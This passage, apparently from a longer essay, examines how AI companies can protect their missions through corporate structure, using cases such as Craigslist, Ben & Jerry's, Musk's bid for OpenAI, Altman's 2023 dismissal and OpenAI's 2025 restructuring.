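The Revlon rule applies only once a board has decided to sell the company for cash or hand control to a new owner. Before that point, directors can refuse even a generous offer if they believe in good faith that the company is worth more on its own. Airgas, an industrial gas supplier, refused a competitor's offer of $70 a share, and a Delaware court upheld the refusal in 2011. Airgas later agreed to sell to another buyer for $143 a share. An ordinary company's chance to protect its mission therefore comes when it decides whether to sell, because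 afterwards it may be too late to choose a buyer based on the mission. Even then, directors who refuse an offer must justify the refusal by the shareholders' interests.

Twitter's sale to Musk shows how strong the pressure can be even before that point. In April 2022 Musk offered $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion, 38% above the price before his purchases of Twitter stock became public. The board first adopted a defence against him, then accepted the offer eleven days after he made it. Technology shares were falling and no rival bidder had come forward. When Musk tried to back out in July, the board sued to make him complete the purchase. This made sense for shareholders, who stood to lose billions of dollars, but it meant forcing a sale to an owner who no longer wanted the company and had spent weeks disparaging it in public. He took over in October and dismissed about half the staff within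 days. Twitter's directors may have worried about what he would do to the platform, but they would have found it very hard to justify taking less money for that reason.

Directors of a public benefit corporation have more discretion. Delaware's statute protects how they balance the public purpose against shareholders' returns, as long as the decision is informed, disinterested and not irrational. Most lawyers therefore expect that such a board could accept the $57 offer, although the courts have hardly tested this. The board could also accept the $58 offer, for the same reason. Under the statute, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in that decision, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. So directors who hold most of their wealth in an AI company's stock can usually still take part.

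The public purpose may not survive a sale. Until 2020, a Delaware company needed the votes of two-thirds of its shares to give up public benefit status. Now a majority is enough unless the certificate of incorporation sets a higher threshold. A buyer with 51% of the votes could elect a new board and then drop the purpose. To prevent this, founders can write a higher threshold into the certificate, which is easy to do before they have outside investors.

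### Craigslist's defence of its culture

eBay v. Newmark (2010) is a warning to founders who believe that controlling most of the shares is enough. Craigslist, the classified advertising site, charged for very few of its listings and made little effort to earn more. Its shareholders were Craig Newmark, its founder; Jim Buckmaster, its chief executive; and eBay, which had bought 28.4% in 2004. In 2007 eBay launched a competing site in the United States. Newmark and Buckmaster feared that eBay might acquire control from their heirs and turn Craigslist into an ordinary business.

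Acting as directors, Newmark and Buckmaster took three steps in January 2008. They staggered the board's elections, so eBay could not elect a director by itself. They adopted a poison pill, which would heavily dilute eBay if it bought more shares and would also make its existing stake hard to sell as a block. They also offered each shareholder one new share for every five it held if it gave Craigslist the right to buy its shares before anyone else could. They both accepted the offer and eBay refused, so eBay's stake fell to 24.9%.

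The Delaware Court of Chancery let the staggered elections stand but cancelled the pill and the new shares. Chancellor William Chandler found that the two men had not shown that Craigslist had a distinctive culture that needed this protection, or that eBay threatened that culture. He also ruled that because they had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken an investor's money, they could not use a pill to carry out a policy that openly rejected making money for the shareholders.

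Delaware did not yet have public benefit corporations when Chandler ruled. That form would have answered part of his objection but might not have answered the rest, because a board that adopts a defence still needs evidence of a real threat and a response in proportion to it. Evidence that a company tests its models for longer than its competitors do, and that the buyer has said it will end that practice, would be much better than a general appeal to culture. Timing also weakened Craigslist's defence, since the directors imposed the new terms on an investor who had bought four years earlier. If they had negotiated the same restrictions in 2004 as a condition of the investment, eBay could have refused to buy or paid less, but it would have had much less reason to complain later.

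### Four restrictions and their gaps

A poison pill works by diluting a hostile buyer's stake. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and its pill takes effect when anyone reaches 15%. If a hostile buyer acquires 15 million shares, every other shareholder may buy one new share at half price for each share they own. If they all do, there are 185 million shares and the buyer's stake drops to about 8%. Buyers almost never let this happen, so in practice a pill forces them to negotiate with the board.

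A poison pill only protects a company from buyers its directors oppose, because the board can cancel the pill whenever it likes. Twitter's board had one and sold the company anyway. A patient buyer can also persuade shareholders to elect directors who will cancel the pill, and Delaware's courts have not let boards write pills that their elected successors cannot remove. A staggered board slows such a takeover, because shareholders elect only a third of the directors each year and need two annual meetings to replace a majority. It does not stop the current directors from agreeing to a sale. Anthropic has a staggered board along with special classes of shares.

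A veto share takes the decision away from the directors. When the news agency Reuters listed on the stock market in 1984, it created a single Founders Share to protect its independence and freedom from bias. A company run by independent trustees held this share, which could outvote all the others if anyone tried to take control. Reuters also barred any shareholder from owning 15% or more.

In 2007 the Canadian publisher Thomson offered to buy Reuters, in a deal that would give the Thomson family about 53% of the merged company, far above the limit. The trustees consented. Their chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that the principles would mean nothing if Reuters was not strong enough to survive by itself. In return, the merged company adopted the Reuters principles and a founders share of its own. The veto therefore had some value, because Thomson had to persuade the trustees and accept conditions.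 But the trustees gave up the ownership limit that the share existed to enforce, and did so for a commercial reason. Trustees of an AI company would probably hear the same argument from managers who could no longer pay for computing power, and would have to rely on those managers for much of the evidence. A share that takes effect only on a change of control also gives its holders no say if the existing owners abandon the mission.

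A seller can instead ask, as DeepMind did, for a covenant, a contractual promise about what the buyer will do after the sale. But the buyer then owns the company to which it made the promise, so that company will not sue to enforce it. The old shareholders have been paid and may not care whether the buyer keeps it.

British takeover rules suggest a partial remedy, which is for the buyer to make enforceable promises. While bidding for Cadbury in 2010, the American food company Kraft said it believed it could keep a factory near Bristol open, but it announced the closure within days of winning control. The Takeover Panel, which regulates bids for British public companies, criticised Kraft publicly but could do little else. Its rules now distinguish a bidder's statement of intention from a formal undertaking, which the Panel can enforce. When the Japanese investor SoftBank bought the chip designer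 Arm in 2016, it undertook to keep the headquarters in Cambridge and at least double the number of British employees within five years. An outsider can check both promises. A promise to give named evaluators access to each new AI model for 30 days before release would be about as easy to check, whereas a promise to "maintain a strong safety culture" would be much harder to enforce. The Panel's rules would not normally cover a private company such as DeepMind, so its founders would have had to name an enforcer in the contract.

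### The board that outlived the sale of Ben & Jerry's

The most ambitious restriction is a board that continues after the sale with power to protect the mission. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's obtained one when Unilever bought it for $326 million in 2000. The agreement gave an independent board primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. The independent directors chose their own successors, so Unilever could not replace them with its own people when they retired.

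Antony Page and Robert Katz argue in *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (2012) that the company's directors could have refused to sell, contrary to the common account that the law forced the founders to take the highest bid. The company had strong takeover defences, and its home state, Vermont, had passed a law that let directors consider interests other than the shareholders'. If Page and Katz are right, the board had the legal power to protect the company's mission and didn't use it, perhaps because it overestimated the danger of being sued.

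The arrangement worked without public conflict for about two decades. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Unilever responded in June 2022 by selling the Israeli business to the local licensee, who kept selling in the settlements. The independent board sued, saying the sale was a decision about the mission and so was the board's to make. Unilever said it was an operational decision. A federal judge refused to block the sale because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, and the two sides settled that December.

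In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement by preventing Ben & Jerry's from speaking in support of Palestinian refugees. The board later added that Unilever had removed the company's chief executive because of his commitment to the social mission. Jerry Greenfield, one of the two founders, resigned in September 2025 and said the independence Unilever had promised was gone. That December Unilever separated its ice-cream business into a new company, Magnum, which introduced a nine-year limit on the terms of Ben & Jerry's directors the same month. The limit removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and made two other members ineligible to continue. Magnum presented it as good governance, and it may be a reasonable rule in general, but in this case it let the owner remove directors who were suing.

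Even so, the Ben & Jerry's board did far better than DeepMind's. It operated for 25 years, took public positions its owner disliked and could go to court. DeepMind's board had three founders who worked for the buyer, and secrecy kept outsiders from noticing that it had stopped meeting. The weak point at Ben & Jerry's was the line between mission and operations, which an AI company would find even harder to draw. Whether to release a model this month or test it for another three is both a commercial and a safety decision. An agreement would have to list such decisions explicitly, give the independent board the final word on them, and prevent the owner from changing the directors' terms alone.

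### Musk's offer for OpenAI

A nonprofit parent makes a hostile purchase much harder, because a nonprofit has no shares to buy. On 10 February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Sam Altman publicly turned the offer down the same day. Musk was already suing OpenAI over its change of structure, and his lawyers then told the court that he would withdraw the bid if the board preserved the charity's mission and stopped trying to convert its assets. He later lost the case when the judge accepted a jury's verdict and dismissed his claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

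The board unanimously rejected the offer on 14 February. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale, and its lawyer wrote that the proposal was not in the interests of the mission. Taylor had also chaired Twitter's board when Musk bought that company, but Twitter's directors answered to shareholders, who had been offered well above the market price. OpenAI's directors answered to a charitable purpose, and the Revlon rule did not apply to the nonprofit, so they could cite the mission as their only reason for refusing.

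Musk's bid was not a severe test of the nonprofit's ability to prevent a sale. He owned a competing AI company, OpenAI's executives opposed him, and investors were about to value the whole business at $300 billion, so few people inside had anything to gain from accepting. The bid did complicate the board's own plan to restructure OpenAI in a way that would reduce the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit had to receive fair value for whatever it gave up, and anyone who thought the compensation too low could now cite Musk's offer. A nonprofit parent is a good defence against a wealthy outsider, but its own directors can still negotiate control away, within the limits set by state authorities.

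### Hiring the staff and licensing the models

A buyer can avoid nearly all these restrictions by hiring the company's staff and licensing its technology instead of buying its shares. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, who had left Google to found the AI company Inflection, along with his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees. Microsoft also agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, reportedly about $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to its models and about $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Investors, who had valued Inflection at $4 billion the year before, reportedly got back between 1.1 and 1.5 times their money.

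After its deal with Microsoft, Inflection still existed, with the same shareholders, a new chief executive and a plan to sell AI to businesses. Its status as a public benefit corporation did not stop the deal. A poison pill or a veto share that applied only to a change of control would not have taken effect, because Microsoft bought no shares. The licence could have included a buyer's covenant, but the people whose habits and judgement the covenant was supposed to protect were already working for Microsoft.

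Nvidia did something similar on a much larger scale in December 2025 with Groq, a designer of AI chips. It took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its president, its founder Jonathan Ross, and other staff. CNBC put the price at about $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's valuation three months earlier. Groq said it would continue as an independent company. At that price, shareholders have little reason to object and directors have little reason to look for a restriction that might apply.

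The imaginary company's rule about offers for more than half of its voting shares would not have applied to either deal. A better trigger would be based on what the buyer ends up with. Britain's competition regulator took this approach to Inflection in September 2024. It decided that the hiring and the licence together amounted to a merger it could review, and then cleared the merger. A company could likewise require its independent decider's approval for any licence of its most capable models to a firm that has hired, or agreed to hire, more than a fifth of the company's researchers within a year.

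The decider could then refuse the licence, and the buyer would get the researchers without the models. That would make the deal less attractive, though perhaps not by much, since a team that has built a model once can usually build a better one with more computing power. Refusing would also deny the company's investors the $650 million, leaving them with an office and some model weights. To keep staff, a company can offer them shares that they lose if they leave early, but a rich buyer can make up the loss. In California, where many AI companies are based, the law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

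## Can a board remove leaders who abandon the mission?

A board's power over its own chief executive is also limited by AI researchers' freedom to leave for a richer employer. For value drift, Shovelain's checklist recommends replacing all or most directors, and usually the chief executive, to restore the mission. OpenAI's directors tried part of this on 17 November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days he was on his way back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

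### Five days in November 2023

On paper, few boards have been freer to act than OpenAI's. The nonprofit controlled the whole group and had no shareholders who could vote out its directors. Usually only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. Three other directors had left earlier that year without being replaced, which left six members, so four votes were enough.

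Those four votes came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The four also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as OpenAI's president the same day. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the board to do its job, but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

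By the next day, investors and staff were pressing the board to take Altman back. On 19 November the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch. On 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. The same day, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened in an open letter to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The employees called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said Microsoft had promised every OpenAI employee a job.

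Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, joined him. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

### The case against Altman

Much of the directors' case became public only in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking for at least a year about removing Altman, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request and began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another.

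Most of the memo's evidence came from Murati. One section alleged that Altman had misled her about whether a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought a new model needed review by OpenAI's internal release panel. Sutskever had never asked Kwon about this. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he does not know whether the model went through the panel, and that he has since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

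Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media former director testifies*. GPT-4's deployment in India was another warning sign for the directors, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Toner said there was no single cause for Altman's removal. She described a pattern of behavior involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Altman testified that he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

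The new board had already commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old directors had lost trust in Altman and had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct did not require them to remove him. It said they did not remove him over concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

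The testimony supports most of this, but WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety seems too sharp. If a chief executive misreports whether a model needs a safety review, that is a problem of both trust and safety. Murati's evidence is mixed. She testified that her own complaints were "completely management related", but during the crisis she texted Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi", as Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

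The board accused Altman of making oversight impossible, so it did not have to prove that he had abandoned the mission. Its accusation was easier to establish, because directors know what a chief executive told them and can compare it with the records. These were probably the best grounds available, but his removal still lasted less than a week.

### Why the board gave way

The most common explanation is that the directors never made a public case. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he couldn't get clear answers about their reasons and called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reported that even Shear, the board's own choice, threatened to resign unless it showed him evidence of wrongdoing. The directors clearly lost support by staying silent. But Murati, who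 had supplied most of the evidence, and Sutskever, who had written it up, both signed the staff letter. If the two people who knew the case best changed sides, a fuller statement might not have persuaded the rest of the staff.

The board also had no prepared successor. According to Toner, Murati told the directors that she did not want to serve unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati could have done that herself by telling her team how much her own complaints had mattered. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati, however, said she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a better justification because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*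 (2026). On either account, the board appointed Murati interim chief executive without finding out whether she would defend its decision, which was the easiest of its mistakes to avoid and possibly the most damaging.

Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $80 billion, up from $29 billion earlier in the year. After the dismissal, outside investors were backing away from the purchase and considering whether to value the equity at zero. This is strong evidence that employees had a financial motive, but weaker evidence that it was why they supported Altman. They wrote about the board's competence and the mission, and people without shares might also have objected to losing their chief executive suddenly and without explanation. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about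 $7 billion by the time of the trial, said he had not been worried about his equity. He backed Altman's return because he feared that the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and called it "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026).

OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power. Altman had told an interviewer that if Microsoft cut OpenAI off from its servers, OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed". Microsoft does not appear to have threatened this, and Nadella says he was reassuring customers that their service would continue. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology probably mattered more. With the licence, its own computers and OpenAI's staff, Microsoft could have continued much of OpenAI's work, so the directors could not expect OpenAI's collapse to take the technology out of use.

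The staff finally defeated the board because they could leave together. A researcher who resigns alone gives up her colleagues and perhaps her shares, and changes very little. Microsoft removed most of these drawbacks by offering to hire everyone. The American Bazaar reported that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had completed the legal work for a subsidiary to employ them. Microsoft therefore had a working contingency plan in a day, and the directors had none, even though they had chosen the date. Nobody knows how many employees would have left, and the directors had to respond before they could find out. Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and Business Insider later reported that many had little wish to work for Microsoft.

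The threat also worked because the directors disagreed about what they were willing to lose. When executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever thought she could be right in extreme circumstances, but not in these. A board that will not accept the company's destruction has to give in to any believable threat of a mass walkout. The directors needed to know whether they agreed about accepting that outcome before they dismissed Altman, but they seem to have discovered their disagreement in front of the executives.

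The remaining directors also briefly considered a merger, and met Anthropic to discuss a deal in which it would take over OpenAI's leadership. Handing the company to a safety-minded rival somewhat resembles the stop-and-assist clause, but the deal was never likely to succeed, because the directors had to agree terms with a competitor over a weekend while most of the staff were organising against the board.

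### Did the staff correct a mistake?

One can reasonably argue that the directors were wrong and the staff corrected their mistake. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors relied on secondhand allegations, some of which Sutskever had never tried to verify. Toner had recently co-written a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's, and Sutskever thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to do so. Murati criticised Altman's management but still wanted him to run the company. On this view, four people were about to destroy a valuable organisation over a breakdown in trust, and the employees, who knew Altman's work better than part-time directors did, stopped them. OpenAI then got a larger and more experienced board. The verdict against Musk does not settle whether the directors were right,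 because his claims concerned OpenAI's change from a charity into a business.

The directors may well have misjudged the case. Even so, the way the staff reversed the decision is little cause for confidence, since most of the people who signed the letter had not seen the evidence. If the board had been completely right about Altman, the share sale would have been in just as much danger and Microsoft's offer just as attractive. The staff would have had the same incentives to reverse the decision either way, so their revolt could not be relied on to correct the board's errors. In a passage quoted by TIME, Toner and McCauley later wrote that without outside oversight, self-regulation by AI companies would prove unenforceable under the pressure of profit.

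### Amoral drift

The Harvard Law Review chapter's theory of where that pressure comes from draws on "amoral drift," a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time.

Their argument depends on how little each shareholder's choice matters. Suppose a shareholder would gain $200 by selling to a bidder who plans to pollute a river, and would give up $1,000 to save the river. She would refuse if her shares were sure to decide the outcome, but if the chance of that is only one in 10,000, refusing costs her $200 for an expected benefit of ten cents, so she sells. The other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder wins even if nearly all of them would have preferred a clean river. Directors who foresee this may start polluting first, to keep the share price high and bidders away.

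The chapter argues that protecting OpenAI's board from shareholders was the wrong defence, because the company had given equity to people it could not do without. It calls them "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who stand to gain enormously from the company's profits and can also cripple it by leaving, whereas an ordinary investor can only sell or complain. Hart and Zingales' arithmetic applies fairly well to the staff letter, because an employee with doubts could tell herself that one signature among 700 would change nothing.

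The theory explains why the board had so little support in November 2023, but that episode is a fairly weak test of it. According to the chapter, employees on plain salaries would want a stable company, while employees with equity would want a profitable and riskier one. Dismissing Altman threatened both stability and profit, so both groups had reason to oppose it. A better test would be a decision that hurt profits without endangering the company, such as a three-month delay to a popular model. The chapter's account of what happened inside OpenAI is also explicitly speculative.

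The proposed remedies rely on financial incentives. A company could grant researchers shares that multiply if it meets safety goals over three years and shrink if it has accidents. An outside body would have to measure the results, because a drifting board could judge itself too generously. Three years is also too short for dangers that appear much later, and few recruits would accept a longer wait. Another proposal is cheap debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, diluting everyone else's holdings. This would give staff and investors a financial reason to resist drift, but somebody would still have to decide when the founders had abandoned the mission.

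Fan and Nguyen, writing in the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology, are more suspicious of the unusual structures. They ask whether AI start-ups that write public goals into their governance end up neglecting ordinary good practice, and they want the law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. The events support their worry, since directors learned about a major product from social media. A committee with a right to regular reports could have kept them better informed. OpenAI's nonprofit board now has such a committee, chaired by Zico Kolter. But the board of 2023 already had an independent majority without equity, and a committee would have had no more power than the full board to stop 700 employees from leaving.

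### Signs of drift that outsiders can check

The directors who dismissed Altman could not point to a particular day when he abandoned the mission. Murati listed her complaints about him in a document dated September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, and other complaints accumulated over the following year. A rule that took effect "if the chief executive abandons the mission" would have been open to dispute throughout that time.

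The directors who had to decide were also parties to the dispute. Altman and Brockman held two of the six seats. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said that after her paper appeared, Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever testified that he had discussed her departure with Altman and at one point had supported it. If Toner had left a few weeks earlier, the board would have had only three of the four votes it used to remove Altman. A plan that lets directors remove a leader for value drift therefore gives that leader a reason to replace them first.

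It seems easier to judge whether a company has kept a pledge of resources. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

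Even this pledge would have made a bad trigger. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, and so had promised the team 20. If it used 1,000 units over the next four years, it could keep its promise while giving the problem only 2% of its computing power. OpenAI could also say until July 2027 that the rest was still to come, and it had named nobody to measure how much the team received. A usable pledge would commit a fixed share of all the computing power the company uses each quarter and have an outsider check the usage logs.

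A safety leader's resignation is a warning sign that is easy to date and hard to fake, since the leader usually gives up money and influence. But the reason for it can be unclear, because people also leave to start companies, as Sutskever and Murati both did, or because they have quarrelled with a manager. A company can also use money to keep people quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing their vested shares. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. A board could address both problems by having an outsider interview every departing safety leader in confidence, under a contract that overrides any promise of silence, and report directly to the independent directors. The resignations of 2024 would have been a clear reason for such an inquiry, but by then three of the four directors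 most likely to order one had left the board.

A failed audit is probably the best of these signs, provided the auditor checks facts and does not try to assess anyone's commitment. Each year the auditor could take ten releases that should have gone through the company's safety review, find out whether they did, and compare the records with what managers told the board. An auditor could have settled the question about Kwon in an afternoon by asking him. The independent directors would need to appoint the auditor and control the fee, so that the company could not choose a friendlier auditor after a bad result. The audit would miss a company that followed its procedures while lowering its standards, which is one reason to use the other signs too.

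### What a board needs before it acts

The board should have its written grounds for removal ready before anyone calls a vote. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. An investigation that has to be this secret cannot question many witnesses. The independent directors could instead permanently retain their own law firm, with a right to routinely see records and interview staff. Staff would then find the firm's questions less alarming, and it could check every serious allegation with someone who was there. The chief executive should normally have a chance to answer, even if only for a day or two while on leave.

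Before being appointed, the interim chief executive should have read the board's grounds for the removal, accepted them in writing and promised to explain them to the staff. An insider knows the company but may be loyal to the person leaving, as the directors discovered with Murati. An outsider such as Shear has no such ties but also no following among the researchers. A sensible board would prepare one candidate of each kind and brief the heads of the main research teams shortly before the announcement.

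A company has to secure its supply of computing power by contract, long before its board dismisses a leader. The supplier could agree not to suspend service, change its prices or withdraw promised investment because the company had changed its leaders. A second supplier able to run at least the existing products would make that promise more believable. The company could also ask its main investor not to recruit its staff as a group for a year after a dismissal. California's law on employee mobility and the competition rules might make that clause unenforceable, so it would be safer to make the investor's licence conditional on not recruiting staff in this way, the same remedy as for a deal like Inflection's. Microsoft might have refused such terms in 2023, when OpenAI badly needed its money. A company that cannot get them should at least know that its board can dismiss the chief executive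 only if its supplier tolerates the decision.

Staff will also want to know what happens to their shares. The company could require anyone who agrees to buy employees' shares to complete the purchase even if the chief executive leaves. Letting the buyer pay less in that case would be more realistic than guaranteeing the original price, since the buyer may have valued the company partly for its leader. The company could promise to make up some of the difference, but this is expensive. At OpenAI's valuation, buying back 1% of the shares would have cost about $800 million. Offering nothing would save money, but several hundred employees could turn against the board once they work out how much its decision has cost them.

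The board should release its public statement with the announcement and include two or three examples it can prove. Lawyers will want to remove them, because a dismissed chief executive can sue and some of the evidence will be confidential. But if the statement refers only generally to candour, employees have to guess what happened, and in 2023 many of them guessed in Altman's favour. The directors could have said in one sentence, without revealing any secrets, that they had learned about ChatGPT from social media. That example could have helped them in November 2023, but Toner didn't tell the story publicly until May 2024.

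## Who can object when a company rewrites its mission?

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 disagreed with him about how he was running OpenAI. But over the next two years, the new board and management planned a different corporate structure together, so any effective objection had to come from outside. OpenAI is the best-documented case of this kind, partly because a charity cannot restructure as quietly as an ordinary company can.

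### From charity to public benefit corporation

| Structure | Who controlled OpenAI | What investors could receive |
|---|---|---|
| 2015: a nonprofit | The nonprofit's directors | Nothing, because it had no shares |
| 2019: the nonprofit, with a capped-profit subsidiary | The nonprofit's directors; Microsoft had no seat on the board | Profits up to a cap |
| October 2025: OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, under the OpenAI Foundation (the renamed nonprofit) | The Foundation's directors, who appoint the company's board | Shares with no cap on profits |

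The 2019 change raised money without transferring control. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024. A scholar of nonprofit accountability wrote in The Conversation that Microsoft's profits were capped at 100 times the initial investment. Profits above the investors' caps were to go to the nonprofit.

Investors pressed for the next change. A $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business. In 2025 Fortune reported that OpenAI also had to restructure by the end of the year to receive the full $40 billion from a round led by SoftBank. OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. In May 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

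When OpenAI completed the change that October, the Foundation received 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation also holds a special class of shares, Class N, and only the holder of those shares can appoint the company's directors. The Conversation confused ownership with votes when it concluded that the nonprofit had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

The nonprofit gave up its claim to the profits above the caps. The newsletter Obsolete reported at the time that the attorneys general let OpenAI abolish them. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps added up to $1 trillion and that investors were paid first. If OpenAI eventually distributed $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules, but would now receive $130 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI distributed $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion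 under the old rules, but would now receive $2.6 trillion. So the nonprofit gains if OpenAI becomes merely a very large company, but loses if OpenAI's technology takes over much of the economy, which is the outcome the caps were meant for.

### The removal of "safely"

An American charity describes its mission every year on its tax return, and the tax authorities can use the description to judge whether the charity still deserves its exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024.

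In 2016 OpenAI's stated mission was to benefit "humanity as a whole, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly. It dropped the sentence about sharing in 2018. In 2021 it replaced helping the world build safe AI with developing and deploying safe AI itself. It added the word "safely" in 2022, when its aim became AI that "safely benefits humanity". In its 2024 tax return, filed in late 2025, the mission is a single sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", with no mention of safety or freedom from financial pressure.

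Removing "safely" probably matters less than it seems to. The new sentence closely follows the OpenAI Charter of 2018, and the nonprofit's binding purpose is in its certificate of incorporation, not its tax return. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general still described the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. The Conversation's author worried that it would be hard to hold directors accountable for safety if the mission did not mention it. That is a fair concern, but a court could reasonably decide that a dangerous system does not benefit all of humanity. The missing words about financial return seem a greater loss because nothing in the new sentence replaces them, though OpenAI could hardly have kept using them honestly after taking $13 billion from Microsoft.

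### Why the attorney general speaks for humanity

If a company breaks a contract, the other party can sue, but a charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous and loosely defined to do the same. If any of them could sue, a charity might spend much of its money on lawyers, but if nobody could, its directors could do as they liked. American law mostly solves this by having the state attorney general act on the beneficiaries' behalf. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice describes the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as representing "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also has authority over OpenAI because state law lets him supervise charities that do business or hold assets there, even if they are incorporated elsewhere.

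A charity's directors can usually sue each other, but this is little help when they agree on the change. Donors have given their money away, so they usually cannot sue unless they attached conditions to the gift or kept some right over it. Employees who took a job because of the mission, and members of the public who believed in it, have even weaker legal grounds to object.

Outside groups and former employees can petition the attorney general. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits according to LAist, wanted the state to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* lists large foundations and the California Teamsters among the signatories of the coalition's petition. Former employees also petitioned Attorney General Rob Bonta. The coalition had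 a precedent in Blue Cross of California, a health insurer. Another precedent is Health Net, a nonprofit health plan that became a for-profit insurer in 1992. California's regulators required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a separate foundation, according to The Conversation.

OpenAI (2025) told Bonta's office in a May 2025 letter that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". The attorneys general did not force a transfer, but they got OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. It is hard to know how much the petitions contributed.

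An attorney general also has the state's interests to protect. Bonta's agreement with OpenAI states that the company brings California thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits, and its first term keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state. Bonta did nothing improper by bargaining for Californians, but he was doing so while also serving as one of humanity's two representatives.

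### The conditions on the restructuring

OpenAI and Bonta's office signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October 2025. Jennings announced very similar conditions the next day. The main conditions are below.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limits |
|---|---|---|
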